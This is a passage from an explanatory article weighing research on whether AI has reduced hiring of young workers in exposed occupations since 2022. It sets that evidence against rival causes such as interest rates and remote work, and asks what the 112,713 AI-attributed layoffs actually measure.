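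Hosseini and Lichtinger also estimate that, compared with other firms, each adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter and had 1.1 fewer leave. They describe the fall in hiring as about 80%, but they seem to divide by an average across all firms. Adopters are much larger than other firms, so the true percentage must be far lower. Size also affects the 4.0 estimate. If every firm cut junior hiring by a tenth, a firm that used to hire 100 would hire ten fewer and a firm that used to hire ten would hire one fewer, so the large adopters would seem to have cut back more. The 9% fall in employment is better evidence because it compares proportional changes.

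The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is surprisingly early for software to have taken over much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped recruiting for jobs they expected AI to do soon. They cite a 2023 Reuters report that IBM would pause hiring as it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI. Such a company is acting on a forecast, as Procter & Gamble did with its plan for 2030, but it doesn't have to announce any cuts. If firms have overestimated AI, they may have to start recruiting juniors again.

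Hosseini and Lichtinger tracked junior employment at each firm from the date of its first AI vacancy. It began to fall about two quarters later and was down 8% after eight quarters. This makes it less likely that a single economy-wide shock in early 2023 caused the decline, but firms seeking AI specialists may already have been planning to reorganize for other reasons.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no such difference in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official employment records. The share of employment in early-career jobs had fallen there too, by roughly 0.6 percentage points in a little over two years, from about 8%. But the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots.

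The Danish estimates are precise enough to limit how much adoption could have contributed to the decline. The largest fall consistent with them is about 0.33 points at an adopting workplace, and about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use. Multiplying the two gives about 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the total decline.

The Danish and American results may both be right, because the studies define adoption differently. Telling employees that they may use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to redesign the work around AI. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before companies had today's AI agents. The Danish comparison makes AI's effect look smaller if some companies stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work but had not yet adopted any, since it counts them as non-adopters. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes and the wider economy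 as possible causes of the decline.

Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a British study in which firms with high AI exposure slowed hiring, particularly for junior positions. But *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Meng and Chen (2026), cites work linking adopting Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to hiring more entry-level software engineers.

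### Declines that began before ChatGPT

David Deming, an economist at Harvard, says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began falling about six months before ChatGPT's release. He argues that something other than AI must have started the decline, because companies did not yet have useful AI.

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet challenged the ADP study on similar grounds in EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports their finding that job advertisements in highly exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022 and then fell roughly in parallel for junior and senior roles. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022. A parallel fall is hard to explain if AI mainly replaces junior workers. However, advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring, because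 employers can leave them online without filling the job.

The turning point is even earlier in the ADP data. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to other occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office staff could work from home and many other people could not. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and AI can't have caused them. A simple return to normal should have stopped there, but relative employment fell another 17 points, to below its 2018–2019 level.

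Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) replies that interest rates affect overall employment but are a poor explanation for a fall concentrated among beginners. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. However, the ADP study's measure of interest-rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make or sell goods, such as construction, so it could miss damage to office employers. Tucker estimates that rate increases may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline by mid-2025, but finds no evidence that they explain the rapid drop in hires.

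The slump in technology hiring after the pandemic boom is a weaker explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations, their estimate hardly changed, and excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller. Exposed occupations also include bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, few of whom owed their jobs to that boom.

It is harder to tell whether remote work, rather than AI, explains the fall in junior hiring. Managers may be reluctant to hire beginners who can't be trained in person. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research by Lambert and Schindler in which AI's apparent effect weakened considerably after they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP's records and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler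 had used online profiles and job advertisements, so the results seem to depend on the data as much as on the method.

Meng and Chen raise an objection that applies to most of this research: young workers' employment in exposed industries showed similar relative falls before generative AI existed. They measured how that employment changed relative to other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. The result was a relative fall of about 16% in the recent period, about 15% around the 2001 recession, and about 18% around the 2008–2009 recession.

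A fall of this size among young workers is therefore not in itself a sign of AI. Unlike the two earlier falls, though, the recent one happened outside a recession, and employment of older workers in exposed industries held steady or rose slightly instead of falling. An employer short of money would usually stop hiring at every age. Meng and Chen do not attribute the decline to AI, and their separate estimate from a household survey shrinks from about 12% to 2% when they combine the data differently.

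They also warn that hiring and separation figures depend on definitions. Someone who starts a job in January and leaves in February can count as both a hire and a separation, or as neither if the data record only who was employed at the end of the quarter. So public data can't reliably distinguish a hiring freeze from employers not replacing workers who leave or not renewing short contracts.

Studies have established fairly well that young people have had more trouble getting into occupations exposed to AI since 2022. AI has probably contributed, because the gap kept growing through mid-2026 and was largest where AI does the task itself. But the decline started too early for AI to be the only cause, and none of these studies reliably estimates how much of it AI caused.

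### Recruitment in late 2026

Employers had about 7.7 million job openings in October 2026, but the number of people on payrolls barely changed in November. In this low-hire, low-fire market, people with jobs can usually keep them, but people seeking their first job suffer more because they need an offer. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) treats the low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. It finds no large AI-related job losses in high-technology industries, which employ about a tenth of college-educated workers.

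A general slowdown could produce some of the gap that researchers attribute to AI. Many of the jobs exposed to AI require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, while workers in other occupations may have started at 18 and already be employed. A hiring freeze would then reduce employment among people aged 22 to 25 more in the exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among people aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, so the difference in starting age is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

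Postings on the job site Indeed suggest that employers increasingly prefer experienced workers. In the year to May 2026, entry-level postings fell by 7.5% and senior postings rose by 14.7%, according to figures collected in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). People with at least ten years' experience were the largest group of applicants for entry-level jobs, at 30%. Competing with them makes it harder for beginners to find work, regardless of what AI can do.

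AI may also raise the requirements for entry-level jobs without eliminating them. Higher Ed Dive reports that the economists Rodgers and Kassens attribute roughly a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to greater demand for the skills that AI jobs require. They describe AI's effect as "narrow, early and age-specific".

In a spring 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, employers planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before. The previous fall, they had planned a 2.4% reduction. These were only plans, but they would be hard to reconcile with a collapse in graduate hiring.

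Challenger's count of hiring plans is less encouraging than it looks, because most of the planned jobs were seasonal. Blumenfeld reports that announced plans through November were up 36% on 2025. The total was 678,188, but about 487,400 of those jobs, or 72%, were seasonal, according to Human Resources Director. That leaves about 191,000 others in eleven months. In November, employers planned 22,884 hires, of which 17,000 were seasonal jobs at the Postal Service and the logistics company DHL Supply Chain. Andy Challenger said most of the year's planned hiring came from "a handful of large employers".

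Even without the seasonal jobs, announced plans would be a poor measure of hiring. US employers hire roughly 5 million people a month, so all the plans announced in eleven months equal about four days of hiring. Retailers and delivery companies publicize their holiday hiring because they need many applicants quickly. An accounting firm has little reason to announce that it is hiring six graduates, and even less to announce that it will hire only three next year.

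The plans also don't count people who leave. A company that recruits 1,000 people while 1,200 leave adds 1,000 to Challenger's hiring total, even though its workforce is shrinking. For the same reason, subtracting the year's 692,510 announced job cuts from its 678,188 planned hires does not give the change in US employment.

### What this means for the 112,713 cuts

The number of jobs that AI has kept employers from filling could be several times 112,713 or well below it. Suppose three million people aged 22 to 25 worked in exposed occupations in November 2022. If the 21-point gap in the ADP data applied to all of them, 630,000 fewer young people would be working in those occupations by June 2026 than if employment there had kept pace with that of other young workers. The 2.2-point gap in the Census Bureau's survey, which runs only to 2024, would mean 66,000 fewer. Neither number estimates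 AI's effect, since other causes contributed and some of those young people found work in other occupations.

The 112,713 figure could therefore be too high as a count of layoffs caused by AI and too low as a measure of AI's effect on employment. For example, if AI caused 40,000 of the announced cuts and employers used it as an excuse for the other 72,713, the figure would be almost three times the number of layoffs AI caused. If AI also led employers to leave 200,000 jobs unfilled, its total effect would be 240,000 jobs, more than twice the figure.

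Evidence that AI has reduced hiring does not support employers' explanations for their layoffs. The companies that stopped recruiting beginners may not be the ones that blamed AI for dismissing experienced staff. In the ADP data, workers over 35 in occupations exposed to AI have mostly kept their jobs, so showing that AI caused a particular layoff still requires evidence of what happened to the work at that company.
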